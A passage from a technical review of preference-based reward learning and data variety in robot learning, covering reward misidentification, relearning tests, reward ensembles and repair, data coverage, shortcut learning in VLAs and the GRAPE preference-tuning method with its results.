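HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner common in preference research, was an exception when the reward model had more data. With 780 comparisons, it followed the same pattern as the other tasks. With 7,140, the learned reward scored the policy trained on the true reward about as high as the policy trained on the learned reward, and with 52,326 it scored the true-reward policy much higher. Tien and colleagues attribute the remaining poor performance to the reinforcement learning. The true reward in HalfCheetah depends almost entirely on forward speed, which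 the reward model received as an input, so success on this benchmark is weak evidence of success on tasks with more complicated rewards.

### What makes misidentification worse

Tien and colleagues then removed distractor features, inputs that have no effect on the true reward, such as the joint angles in Reacher. Performance in Reacher improved drastically, then fell almost linearly as they added distractors back. Removing distractors did not help in Feeding, where the main error was misusing a relevant feature, the spoon's position relative to the mouth.

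Noisy labels also made the policies much worse, even though test accuracy stayed high and one of the noisy teachers, which chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry probabilities, mislabelled under 3% of pairs. Some reward models with a validation accuracy of 99.5% led to worse policies than others with 98.5%.

The researchers also used EPIC to measure how far the learned rewards were from the true one. EPIC is a distance between reward functions that ignores certain differences that cannot change the best policy. The result depends on the states over which EPIC compares the two functions. The table covers two experiments, one on label noise and one on the size of the reward network.

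| Reward model | Distance on the reward model's training data | Distance on states from policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-free labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |

In both experiments, the reward model that was more accurate on its own data was less accurate in the states the policy later visited. Choosing a reward model by its fit to held-out comparisons could therefore lead to the worse one being chosen.

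Hidden information caused the largest drop. In one version of Feeding, the observations did not include what happened to the food. A policy trained on the true reward still succeeded in 99.0% of attempts, so it did not need to observe the food. The reward model did need to. Success after training on the learned reward was 97.3% with full observations and 4.0% without the food information, because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled what was on it. (The 97.3% is well above the 60.3% in the main experiment, perhaps because of a larger reward network. Feeding with the full dataset was the one case in which larger networks steadily helped.)

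A reward model can also have all the relevant inputs and fail to combine them. In a scratching task, a scratch counts only if the tool touches the target, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. More data, larger networks, perfect labels and the removal of distractors did not produce a policy that could scratch. Adding an input that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred raised performance sharply.

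Because the policies went wrong in unfamiliar states, Tien and colleagues tried penalising such states. They trained a second network, a discriminator, to distinguish the reward model's training data from the states and actions that arise in policy training. They used its output to estimate the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two distributions differ, and subtracted a multiple of it from the learned reward. Multiples from 0.01 to 10 all failed to help, and performance became even worse. The discriminator stayed fixed during policy training, and the agent seems to have exploited its errors as well as the reward model's. The researchers still expect that another form of penalty could work.

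### Checks on a learned reward

Task success alone can also be a misleading check. *CriticHack* (2026) examines reward models that score a robot's attempts from camera images and a task description. Training a policy on such a reward made the robot succeed more often, but also handle the wrong object more often. The reward model's accuracy looked fine too, because it still separated successes from failures.

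The explanation applies to training with a penalty of strength β for straying from a reference policy, as in the derivation of DPO. If π<sub>old</sub> is the reference, the best policy changes the probability of each trajectory τ as follows:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(\tau) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

Suppose a robot succeeds in 20% of attempts, picks up the wrong object in 10% and fumbles in 70%. These outcomes score 1, 0.8 and 0, and β is 0.5. The new shares are 55%, 19% and 26%. Wrong-object failures nearly double because they score much better than the fumbles they replace. The reward model's measured accuracy stays high because most of the failed attempts are fumbles, which are easy to recognise as failures.

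A learned reward can look wrong on inspection and still train good policies. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward models on true reward values rather than comparisons. In one grid world, the agent had to reach a goal block, which disappeared from view when the agent covered it. The network learned to output a reward of 1 when no goal block was visible and 0 otherwise. With a second goal in the world, the output for reaching either goal fell to about 0, and the output elsewhere became slightly negative. New policies trained on this reward still did almost exactly as well as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal scored higher than anything else. The same reward would fail if the world contained an object that removed all the goals, since the agent would learn to head for that object.

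A learned reward should therefore be judged by the behaviour it produces, and the most direct test is to train a new agent on it. McKinney and colleagues call this relearning. They first train an agent and a reward model together in the usual loop. They then freeze the reward model, train a randomly initialised agent on it and score that agent by the true reward. The task and the robot stay the same, but the new agent starts out clumsy and passes through states that the comparisons may not have covered.

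Their main experiment, in HalfCheetah, used a fixed number of comparisons (2,000, of 50-step segments) and varied the original agent's total training up to 8 million steps. Each setting had ten runs of reward learning with five new agents per run, making 50 relearning runs. As mentioned earlier, more training helped the original agent but harmed the new ones.

The likely reason is the mix of segments the teacher saw. With 1 million steps, the segments covered poor, middling and good running fairly evenly. With 8 million, they came overwhelmingly from good running, so the reward model had few examples of the transition from bad to good. The original agent learned to run using earlier versions of the reward model, but a new agent has to learn from the final version alone. McKinney and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis and did not test it by changing the mix of segments directly.

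They argue that a method whose reward fails this test has learned a policy and used the reward only as a training aid. That may be enough if the robot will only do the training task, but not if the purpose is to reuse the reward for another robot or a better algorithm.

In a ten-by-ten grid world where the agent had to reach a corner, however, longer training did not noticeably harm relearning, although the learned reward's EPIC distance from the true one began to grow after 400,000 steps. The researchers caution that their tasks and true rewards were simple, that relearning may fail for other reasons in more complex tasks, and that the changes that helped here may not help at a larger scale.

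### Averaging several reward models

One of those changes was a reward ensemble, a group of networks whose average output serves as the reward. McKinney and colleagues tested it in a grid world of two rooms joined by a narrow gap, where the agent earned reward for staying in the inside room. The original agents mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little about the outside room. With a single reward network, some new agents did much better than the original and almost as many did much worse, with returns close to zero. With five networks, every new agent did at least as well as the original agent from its run. The ensemble made hardly any difference to the original agents, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the benefit.

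Individual networks sometimes gave cells in the outside room a higher reward than any cell in the inside room. Averaging reduces such errors when the networks disagree. If five networks score an outside cell at 12, 3, 1, 0 and −2, the average is 2.8, so a cell with a true reward of 10 remains more attractive.

Averaging does not remove an error that all the networks share. Five networks trained on the toy data could all extrapolate the reward x to the right of 0. Disagreement between them would then be a poor warning sign too, and there is some evidence of this from language models. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its errors. Gleave and Irving thought this was partly because the networks were similar, having all come from the same pretrained model. Choosing comparisons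 by the ensemble's uncertainty worked no better than choosing them at random.

### Asking for different comparisons

In the toy case, one comparison on the right-hand side exposed the error. The usual training loop should supply such comparisons, because the policy moves to states that the learned reward scores too highly, and the teacher then compares its behaviour there. Tien and colleagues tested this with 50 rounds of new queries, in an experiment they describe as preliminary. In each round, they took ten trajectories from the current policy, compared them with one another and with the earlier trajectories, and continued training both the reward model and the policy. Test error remained very low, but the policy still performed poorly. This may be because a robot's state has many dimensions, so ruling out one wrong reward can leave many others that fit.

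Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, worked with a fixed set of trajectories and chose more carefully which to compare. They built six grid-world tasks with misleading correlations. In three of the tasks, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves. In trajectories that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water coincides with success, so a reward model may learn to reward standing still anywhere. At most a tenth of the trajectories had low returns, as might be true of data from a real robot whose failures are expensive.

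IMPEC picks the trajectory whose rank would most reduce the uncertainty in the reward network's weights. It then finds that trajectory's place in a sorted list by asking for comparisons. If the new trajectory beats the fifth in the list, it must also beat everything below the fifth, so a few answers yield many labels.

With the same number of queries, IMPEC had a higher average return than ordinary preference learning on all six tasks, for example 17.7 against 8.7 in a task with lava to avoid. The statistical evidence is mostly weak, with five runs per method and p-values between 0.08 and 0.37 on five of the tasks. In a larger comparison, 2 of 25 IMPEC runs failed, against 6 of 25 for the ordinary method (p = 0.082). Two simpler ways of choosing informative pairs were often statistically indistinguishable from the ordinary method. In the lava task, the ordinary method needed ten times as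 much data to become as consistent as IMPEC.

IMPEC's clearest gain came in a transfer task where the goal was usually in one place during training but could be elsewhere in the test. Its average return was 7.2, against 3.5 (p = 0.01). In another transfer task, where the agent had to go to the correct door, all the methods did badly. The comparisons contained little noise, and Chen and colleagues warn that IMPEC may be sensitive to it, since one wrong answer can put a trajectory in the wrong place and produce many wrong labels.

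### Repairing a hand-written reward

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts with a reward written by a person and adds a correction learned from comparisons. In each round, a policy trains on the current reward, and the teacher compares the policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, which need not perform well. The trained policy's behaviour reveals where the current reward is too high.

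The loss function has three parts:

1. The usual preference loss makes the corrected reward agree with the labels.
2. A penalty keeps g near zero on pairs that the written reward already ranks correctly.
3. When the written reward ranks a pair wrongly, a penalty keeps g near zero on the preferred trajectory, so that the correction mostly lowers the score of the other one.

In the toy case, the written reward is x, the reference stays at −0.5 and the trained policy stops at 1. The teacher prefers the reference. The preference loss alone could either raise the score at −0.5 or lower the score at 1, but the third part favours lowering the score at 1, where the error is. Any correction below −1.5 at that point reverses the ranking. The fully correct correction is −2, so further comparisons would still be useful.

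The researchers tested the method, PBRR, in four simulated settings where the written reward had known flaws: pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing, motorway traffic and a grid world in which an agent waters tomatoes. The written traffic reward, for example, measured average speed, and the automated cars learned to block a slip road so that no other vehicles could join. With simulated labels, PBRR had matched or beaten every alternative by the end of training. The alternatives included learning a reward from scratch and learning a correction with the usual loss. PBRR also worked with a randomly initialised reference policy.

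New policies with different random seeds could reliably learn from the repaired reward, so it passed a version of the relearning test. Longer training on that reward maintained or improved performance in the traffic and pandemic settings. In the insulin setting, performance eventually declined, which suggests that longer training exposed errors that the comparisons had not corrected. These tests used the same environments in which the reward was repaired, so they do not show that a repaired reward transfers to a new task. The method also requires someone to write a roughly sensible reward first, which preference learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

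### Limiting confidence in the scores

Bai, Zhao and colleagues, in *STAR* (2025), restrain both the reward model and the policy. Their first change concerns the cross-entropy loss, which keeps falling as the gap between the two segments' total rewards grows, so training pushes the gap ever wider. Replacing each label of 1 with 1 − ε, and each 0 with ε, gives the gap a finite best value:

$$R(A) - R(B) = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

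This is 4.6 for ε = 0.01 and 2.2 for ε = 0.1. The second change adds a cautious critic that computes values only from actions in the replay buffer. A penalty applies when the policy departs from the actions this critic rates highest.

On six locomotion and manipulation tasks with a scripted teacher, STAR's average score was 34.8% higher than that of the best earlier method in the comparison. Both the limit on the gap and the policy penalty contributed. In the Meta-World task of sweeping an object into a hole, the success rate was 81.2% with both, 59.7% with only the penalty, 51.4% with only the limit and 41.6% with neither. In a running task, STAR overestimated the value of states by 7%, compared with 25% and 32% for two earlier methods.

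These results measure feedback efficiency, because Bai and colleagues scored the agents on their training tasks. Limiting the gap would not solve the toy problem, because x and −|x| give the same gap for every pair in the data. The policy penalty could help there by discouraging moves to the right that the replay buffer doesn't contain. But PEBBLE-style training keeps adding the policy's own experience to the buffer, so the critic can end up trained on actions that no teacher has judged.

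### Asking for reasons

A teacher can also say why one trajectory is better. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that should pick up a box big enough for toys. If every comparison shows a large red box and a small blue one, the reward model can fit the labels perfectly using colour instead of size. The teacher can remove this ambiguity by adding the reason "because it picks up the large box".

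Their method, ReCouPLe, represents the trajectory as a vector φ and uses a frozen language model to turn the reason into a vector ψ. It then splits φ into a part that points along ψ and a remainder:

$$\phi_{\parallel} = \frac{\phi \cdot \psi}{\|\psi\|^2}\,\psi, \qquad \phi_{\perp} = \phi - \phi_{\parallel}$$

Training requires the part of the reward tied to the teacher's stated reason to account for the teacher's choice. One version of the method also pushes the rest of the reward to be equal for the two trajectories, so a feature such as colour cannot explain the preference unless the teacher mentioned it. A looser version only requires the stated reason to matter more than the rest.

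The researchers tested the reward models outside the training distribution by swapping the colours in the scenes. Across their tests under such shifts, the learned reward was up to 1.5 times as accurate as the alternatives, which included a model trained on the same comparisons without reasons.

Reasons seem to help most with distractors such as colour. They may help less with an error like the one in Feeding, where the reason "because the spoon is closer to the mouth" identifies the right feature, but both the distance and the signed difference still fit the training data. And if the observations don't record whether the food is still on the spoon, the reward model cannot use the reason "because it didn't spill".

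## How the variety of training data changes generalisation

Policies and reward models both go wrong mainly where they have no data. Collecting more data often fails to fix this when the new data resembles the old, as the extra comparisons did in the Itch Scratching task.

The amount of data is the number of trajectories or comparisons, and its variety is how much they differ. They can differ in their starting states, objects, scenes or tasks, and the recorded behaviour can range from clumsy to expert. The teacher can compare a success with a failure, or compare two near-successes. These kinds of variety have different effects, and an experiment that adds one often adds another by accident.

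### Coverage as a ratio

Coverage is how much of the space of relevant states and actions the data contains. Theorists often measure it with the concentrability coefficient, which *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) defines for a policy π as

$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{\mu^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu_D(s,a)}$$

Here μ<sup>π</sup>(s, a) is how often the policy reaches state s and takes action a, and μ<sub>D</sub>(s, a) is how often the same combination occurs in the data.

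Suppose a good policy spends 80% of its steps on carrots in the middle of the table and 20% on carrots at the edge, while the data is 99% middle and 1% edge. Dividing the policy's share by the data's share gives 0.81 for the middle and 20 for the edge. The coefficient is the larger ratio, 20. Collecting ten times as much data in the same proportions leaves it at 20, but raising the edge's share of the data to 5% lowers it to 4.

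*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) summarises a 2021 result by Rashidinejad and colleagues that connects this ratio to the amount of data an offline algorithm needs. The number of samples needed to guarantee a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to the optimal policy's coefficient, so lowering the coefficient from 20 to 4 cuts the number of samples by four-fifths. If the data contains no carrots at the edge, the coefficient is infinite, and no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data.

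This guarantee requires the data to cover only one good policy, but some methods need broader coverage. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024), which studies language models, proves that offline methods such as DPO need global coverage to reach the best policy, which roughly means that the data must cover everything a policy might do. Partial coverage is enough for reinforcement learning that collects fresh experience.

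Learning from comparisons of whole trajectories also requires broader data coverage than learning from rewards for single steps. *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Uehara and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes coverage per step from coverage per trajectory. Suppose a task has ten steps and the data contains the right action half the time at each step, independently of the other steps. A policy that is always right takes the right action 1/0.5 = 2 times as often as the data does at each step. But it produces a fully correct trajectory 1,024 times as often, because only one trajectory in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 in the data is right throughout.

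For example, in a two-step task where a robot can move slowly or fast at each step, every recorded trajectory might have one slow step and one fast step. If each speed appears at each step in half of the data, the per-step ratio is never more than 2. However, if the teacher is indifferent between slow-then-fast and fast-then-slow, a reward for moving slowly fits the labels exactly as well as a reward for moving fast. Comparing a trajectory that is slow at both steps with one that is fast at both would distinguish the two rewards, but the data contains no such comparison.

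Zhan and colleagues proved that in some problems with good per-step coverage, the expected shortfall stays above a fixed level no matter how many comparisons the learner has. Their algorithm, like Lazzati and Metelli's proposal, chooses the policy that does best under the worst reward that fits the labels well. The number of comparisons it needs grows at most in proportion to the per-trajectory ratio, and can be much smaller if the reward has a simple form, such as a weighted sum of a few known features.

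These ratios are less useful for a robot with a camera. Hardly any two camera images are identical, so every new kitchen counts as a state with no training data, and the coefficient is infinite. Robots can still work in some new kitchens because their networks respond to new images much as they do to similar training images. Only experiments can show how varied the training data must be for this to happen.

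### Moving the goal and nothing else

A controlled way to widen coverage is to edit experience that the agent already has. *Understanding when Dynamics-Invariant Data Augmentations Benefit Model-Free Reinforcement Learning Updates* (Corrado and Hanna, 2023) studies edits that turn one recorded step into another that is possible under the same physics. For instance, when a robot pushes a block towards a target, the target's position does not affect how the block moves, so a program can move the target in the record and recompute the reward.

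Moving the target increases coverage by adding new combinations of block and target positions. It also adds successes, because the new target sometimes lies exactly where the block is. Corrado and Hanna separated the two effects with a version that only chose targets away from the block, so none of the edited steps was a success.

In the transfer test, agents trained on goals from one quadrant of the goal area and were then tested on goals from all of it. On the simulated arm tasks, the version without extra successes did about as well as the full version, so coverage explained most of the improvement. Extra successes mattered more in a simple navigation task, where a dot moves across a square to a goal. Coverage without them helped about as much as doubling the agent's ordinary experience, but when 5% of the edited steps were successes, agents outperformed those with eight times the ordinary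 experience.

Extra successes made little difference to transfer on the arm tasks, but they helped agents learn the pushing task faster when the training and test goals came from the same area.

The method depends on knowing in advance which changes do not affect the physics. Transitions generated by a learned model are not similarly guaranteed to be physically possible. The main experiments rewarded only success and used compact descriptions of the state instead of camera images.

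### How many rooms and objects a robot needs

Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, measured how the variety of training data affects generalisation on real robots. People recorded more than 40,000 demonstrations with hand-held grippers, and the group trained diffusion policies to imitate them, without rewards or preference labels. In one of the two main tasks, the robot holds a bottle over a mug as if to pour, then puts the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it places a computer mouse on a mouse pad. Testers scored each attempt, scaled here from 0 to 1, and every test used environments or objects absent from training.

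The gap between the score S and a perfect score shrank approximately as a power law:

$$1 - S = \beta N^{-\alpha}$$

N is the number of training objects, training environments, or environment-object pairs in which each environment has its own object. Fitting this formula to the group's published scores for runs that used all the demonstrations gives the following gaps.

| What varied in training and was new in the test | Pouring | Placing the mouse |
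|---|---|---|
| Objects | 0.83 N<sup>−0.70</sup> | 0.83 N<sup>−0.70</sup> |
| Environments | 1.18 N<sup>−0.84</sup> | 0.83 N<sup>−0.47</sup> |
| Both, in pairs | 1.07 N<sup>−0.58</sup> | 1.26 N<sup>−0.68</sup> |

In the pouring task, doubling the number of pairs therefore reduces the gap by about a third. For the mouse task, Lin and colleagues calculated that a score of 0.99 would require 1,191 pairs. This extrapolates far beyond the data, because each curve is based on six points, the largest at 32 pairs.

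Scores did not follow a clear power law in the number of demonstrations per environment. They rose quickly at first and then levelled off at about 50 demonstrations per pair, or 400 in total for 8 pairs, 800 for 16 and 1,600 for 32. In a larger collection with 16 environments and 64 objects, the pouring score was 0.48 with 64 demonstrations, 0.78 with 800 and 0.73 with 6,400. The next section describes a similar plateau for a VLA.

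When the amount of data is fixed, spreading demonstrations over more situations seems to help only if each situation still gets enough of them. In the same results, the score with about 900 pouring demonstrations was 0.63 for 8 pairs, 0.77 for 16 and 0.84 for 32. With only about 230 demonstrations, 8 pairs scored 0.69 and 32 pairs scored 0.58. The 32 pairs then had only about seven demonstrations each, which was probably too few for the policy to learn the movement well. Scores on the mouse task dropped similarly between 16 and 32 pairs.

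Lin's group then applied the recipe of 32 pairs with 50 demonstrations each to two new tasks. Four people collected the data in one afternoon. In eight new environments with new objects, the robot folded towels successfully in 87.5% of attempts and unplugged chargers in 90%.

Each of these policies learned a single task, and the new objects were always of a familiar type, so the power laws are not evidence about unseen tasks. The results also relied on variety from outside the robot data, because the policies used DINOv2, a vision network pretrained on a large collection of images. With the same pouring data, a policy with a fine-tuned DINOv2 scored 0.90, and one with a network of the same design trained from scratch scored 0.03.

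### Varied behaviour and varied comparisons

A reward model's training data also needs to include behaviour of varying quality. In the HalfCheetah relearning experiments, a reward model trained mostly on good running gave poor guidance to an agent that had not yet learned to run.

*Improving Reward Model Generalization from Adversarial Process Enhanced Preferences* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes APEC, a method for getting a wider range of comparisons without a human teacher. APEC starts with imperfect demonstrations and trains a policy by adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network learns to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrations and the policy learns to make that harder. Since the policy tends to improve during training, APEC pairs versions from widely separated stages and labels the later version's behaviour as better. Earlier methods added random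 noise to a single policy, which mostly produces worse versions of the same behaviour.

On eight continuous-control tasks, some with camera images as input, APEC's comparisons covered more behaviour than those of the alternatives. The resulting reward models were closer to the true rewards and trained better policies. So "generalization" in the title refers to scoring a wider range of behaviour correctly, and the results do not concern transfer to a new task or robot. Choosing distant stages makes the labels reliable because the two versions differ so much, but the reward model may learn little from such easy comparisons about the difference between good and very good behaviour.

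Varied behaviour can also help without any labels. In *GenRL* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2024), an agent learns a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop after each action. The training data, which has no rewards or text, combines the replay buffers of agents practising particular tasks with recordings of an agent exploring. A user then specifies a task with a sentence or a video, and the agent practises it inside the world model. Exploration data should be valuable because the agent can only practise reliably in situations that the world model has learned to predict.

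The benchmark has 35 tasks, covering four simulated walking or running bodies and a robot arm in a kitchen. On 14 tasks that were in the training data, GenRL scored 0.80 on average, where 0 is a random policy and 1 an expert, and the best alternative scored 0.70. The arm's scores ranged from 1.00 for sliding a cabinet open and 0.97 for the microwave to 0.62 for the burner and 0.46 for the light switch. Since the data included these tasks, the scores do not measure transfer. They also do not show how much the exploratory recordings contributed, because every dataset combined them with task practice. Mazzaglia and colleagues report that the agent can learn further tasks from a prompt without additional data. Wide exploration would probably matter most for those tasks.

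### When the scene gives away the task

Large robot datasets usually merge recordings from many laboratories. The best known, Open X-Embodiment, has more than a million trajectories, but each laboratory used its own rooms, cameras, robots and tasks. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) instructed three policies trained on this dataset to put a spoon on a towel in simulation. All three consistently reached for a Coke can instead. Picking up the can was a task from a different part of the dataset, so the policies had apparently learned to rely on the scene's appearance and ignore the instruction.

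Xing and colleagues call this shortcut learning. They measure the opportunity for it by how much an irrelevant factor v, such as the camera's viewpoint, reveals about a relevant factor u, such as the position of the object. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no viewpoints and no positions, the normalised mutual information is

$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{4}{D + 4}$$

D is the sum, in bits, of the entropies of position and viewpoint in both sub-datasets. If each sub-dataset has one position and one viewpoint, D is 0 and the result is 1, so the position can be determined completely from the viewpoint. If each has four equally likely positions and four equally likely viewpoints, each of the four entropies is 2 bits, so D is 8 and the result is 1/3.

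The clue remains despite the lower figure. The viewpoint no longer determines the exact position, but it still identifies an image's sub-dataset with certainty. Removing the clue requires the same viewpoints to occur with both sets of positions.

In simulated tests, the group trained policies on two sub-datasets, each with its own range of viewpoints and object positions, and then swapped the viewpoints. Policies that had relied entirely on the shortcut never succeeded. Policies could succeed when the viewpoints within each sub-dataset varied more, or when the two ranges were closer together.

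Another test had the opposite result. The researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own, so each viewpoint identified a single task. For MiniVLA, a small VLA, success on the swapped combinations dropped to zero.

Xing's group found the same problem with a real robot arm when they fine-tuned π₀, a large VLA, on two objects, each filmed from a different camera position. When they swapped the cameras, the robot succeeded in 20% of attempts. After they added demonstrations of a third object filmed from both positions, it succeeded in 75%. The added demonstrations did not show either original object from its new camera position, so the policy seems to have learned more generally that camera position was irrelevant. Generating an image of each scene from the other camera position raised success from 20% to 55%. Adding the third object also increased the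 amount of data, but more recordings of the original two combinations would have left the correlation between object and camera position intact. These were small experiments, and the group did not identify which shortcuts policies learn from Open X-Embodiment as a whole.

In Lin's experiments, each environment also had its own object, but the robot had to do the same task everywhere, so recognising the room gave it no hint about what to do.

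Reward models could learn such shortcuts from comparisons merged across laboratories. If most successful clips came from one laboratory and most failures from another, a reward model could fit the labels by scoring clips according to the room they show.

### Variety that helps less, or gets in the way

In *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared kinds of variety while keeping the amount of data fixed. They drew three samples, each 10% of AgiBot World, a dataset of about a million trajectories from one model of two-armed robot. The first sample came from 10% of the scenes, the second from the 10% of tasks most relevant to the tests, and the third from every task, using 10% of each task's trajectories. They pretrained a VLA on each sample, then fine-tuned all three on the same demonstrations of four household tasks, such as folding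 shorts and making a sandwich.

The average scores, out of 1, were 0.33 with few scenes, 0.36 with few tasks and 0.46 with the full range. The sample with few tasks scored lower than the full range even though more of its trajectories involved the skills the tests required (71% against 59%).

Variety of scenes seemed to matter a little more than variety of tasks when the test conditions changed. With new objects and environments, training on the full range of data gave a score 0.13 higher than training on the sample with few scenes, and 0.08 higher than training on the sample with few tasks. Shi and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant, but it is small, and restricting the scenes probably also removed tasks that occurred only in the excluded scenes.

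More data still helped when its variety was preserved. The average score rose from 0.47 with 100,000 pretraining trajectories to 0.58 with a million. The fitted exponent was only −0.08, so doubling the data reduced the gap to a perfect score by about 5%. In Lin's pouring task, doubling the number of environment-object pairs reduced that gap by about a third, although the two studies' tasks and training differ too much for an exact comparison.

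Variety of robot bodies mattered less than many researchers had assumed. Shi's group compared a model pretrained on AgiBot World, which covers one kind of robot, with a model pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, which covers 22 kinds, including those used in the tests. After fine-tuning on a simulated Franka arm, the multi-robot model was slightly better with 125 demonstrations per task, the two were equal with 250, and the single-robot model was better with more. On a real two-armed robot, the single-robot model had an average score of 0.43 against 0.38 and was ahead on four of five tasks. Both models were given demonstrations from the new robot, so the tests measured adaptation to a new body, not immediate transfer. The datasets also differ in quality and content, so the comparison does not prove that variety of bodies has no value, but it suggests that consistent data from one kind of robot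 can make up for a lack of variety.

Adding a varied dataset can make a policy worse. Shi and colleagues cite OpenVLA, an open vision-language-action model that performed better after its developers removed DROID, a dataset recorded in 564 scenes.

Differences between demonstrators can also be harmful. Two people may move a bottle along the same path at different speeds. A policy that predicts the next few actions as a block then gets two targets for the same image, a short movement from the slow person and a long one from the fast person. The image usually doesn't explain the difference, so the variation acts like noise.

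Shi's group trained a network to predict the typical speed for each observation and rescaled the demonstrations to match. This raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.53, about as much as using 2.5 times the pretraining data. The rescaling kept differences in the path, such as approaching an object from the left or the right, because a policy may need these alternatives. Lin's group had similarly advised its demonstrators to keep their movements and timing consistent but to start each demonstration with the gripper in a different pose.

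## Tuning robot policies on preferences and testing them on unseen objects and scenes

Demonstrations mostly show a robot succeeding, so a policy that imitates them learns little about its own mistakes. In *GRAPE*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained OpenVLA on comparisons between its own attempts, including failed ones. OpenVLA first imitated demonstrations recorded on the group's robot, then attempted each task several times. A program ranked the attempts, and a version of DPO made the better ones more likely and the worse ones less likely.

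### Applying DPO to whole trajectories

In GRAPE, the answer in the DPO loss is a trajectory ζ that follows an instruction q, and its probability is a long product. Each step contributes the probability that the policy chooses the recorded action and the probability that the world then responds as it did, for example that the carrot slips. Nobody knows the second kind of probability, but it is the same under the policy and the reference, so it cancels in DPO's ratio of the two. Taking logarithms turns the rest into a sum:

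$$S(\zeta) = \log\frac{\pi(\zeta|q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\zeta|q)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{\pi(a_t|o_t,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t|o_t,q)}$$

Here o<sub>t</sub> is the camera image at step t. Replacing the two log ratios in the DPO loss with S for the preferred trajectory ζ<sub>w</sub> and the rejected one ζ<sub>l</sub> gives GRAPE's loss:

$$L_{\text{TPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,S(\zeta_w) - S(\zeta_l)\,]\big)$$

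Small changes add up over a trajectory. If two attempts last 100 steps each, and training makes every action in the preferred attempt 1% more likely and every action in the rejected attempt 1% less likely, the preferred attempt as a whole becomes 2.7 times as likely. The summed log-probability changes for the two attempts differ by 2, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.60.

The loss does not identify which action caused a failure. If the robot grasps the carrot correctly and then drops it beside the plate, training lowers the probability of both the grasp and the drop. The preferred attempt offsets this only if it contains a similar grasp. Step-wise DPO, which Zhang's group used as a baseline, compares individual actions instead, but it needs a judgement about every step.

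### Ranking the robot's own attempts

The ranking requires no human labels. A vision-language model splits a task such as putting a grape in a bowl into stages: grasping the grape, moving it and dropping it. Other vision models locate key points, such as the centre of the grape, and GPT-4o writes a short program that computes a cost for each stage. For grasping, the cost can simply be the distance between the gripper and the grape. With C<sub>i</sub> as the cost of stage i, the stage score is

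$$R_{\text{ext}}(\zeta) = \prod_i e^{-C_i} = e^{-\sum_i C_i}$$

and the total score is

$$R(\zeta) = 0.01\,R_{\text{self}}(\zeta) + 0.01\,R_{\text{ext}}(\zeta) + 2\,I_{\text{success}}(\zeta)$$

R<sub>self</sub> is the logarithm of the trajectory's probability under the current policy, and I<sub>success</sub> is 1 for success and 0 for failure. The best and worst of five attempts at a task form a pair.

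Zhang and colleagues multiply the scores for each stage so that an early failure lowers the whole score. But this product, the stage score, equals the exponential of the negative summed costs, so on its own it ranks attempts exactly as the total cost would. The costs in the published examples are never negative, so the stage score cannot exceed 1. It adds at most 0.01 to the total, while success adds 2, so it should decide only near-ties. Yet removing it lowered average success in simulation from 43.1% to 36.8%. The software may scale the costs differently from the formula, or some of the difference may be chance.

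The self-evaluation scores attempts higher if the policy already found them likely. It also scores short attempts higher, because each additional step lowers the probability of the whole attempt. Average success was 38.6% without the self-evaluation and 34.4% without the success term. Pairing a random success with a random failure gave 34.6%, compared with 29.5% for imitation alone, so the choice of pairs accounts for much of the improvement. Repeating the cycle with new attempts raised average success only slightly, from 43.1% after one round to 44.9% after three.

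Changing the costs changes which behaviour the robot learns. When the group put more weight on avoiding collisions, the real robot's collision rate fell from 53.3% to 29.8%. Putting more weight on short paths reduced the average attempt from 142 steps to 126.

### The real-robot trials

For the real robot, the group trained OpenVLA to imitate 320 demonstrations, 220 of picking and placing and 50 each of pressing buttons and knocking things over. The preference data consisted of only 30 trajectories, selected from 75 attempts at 15 tasks. The group then tested each policy in 300 trials, ten on each of 30 tasks.

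| Test | Trials | Imitation | Step-wise DPO | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 40 | 45.0% | 50.0% | 67.5% |
| New backgrounds or clutter | 80 | 35.0% | 42.5% | 55.0% |
| Unseen objects | 40 | 25.0% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Varied actions | 70 | 24.3% | 30.0% | 35.7% |
| Reworded instructions | 40 | 45.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Instructions about left and right | 30 | 20.0% | 33.3% | 46.7% |
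| All | 300 | 32.3% | 39.3% | 50.3% |

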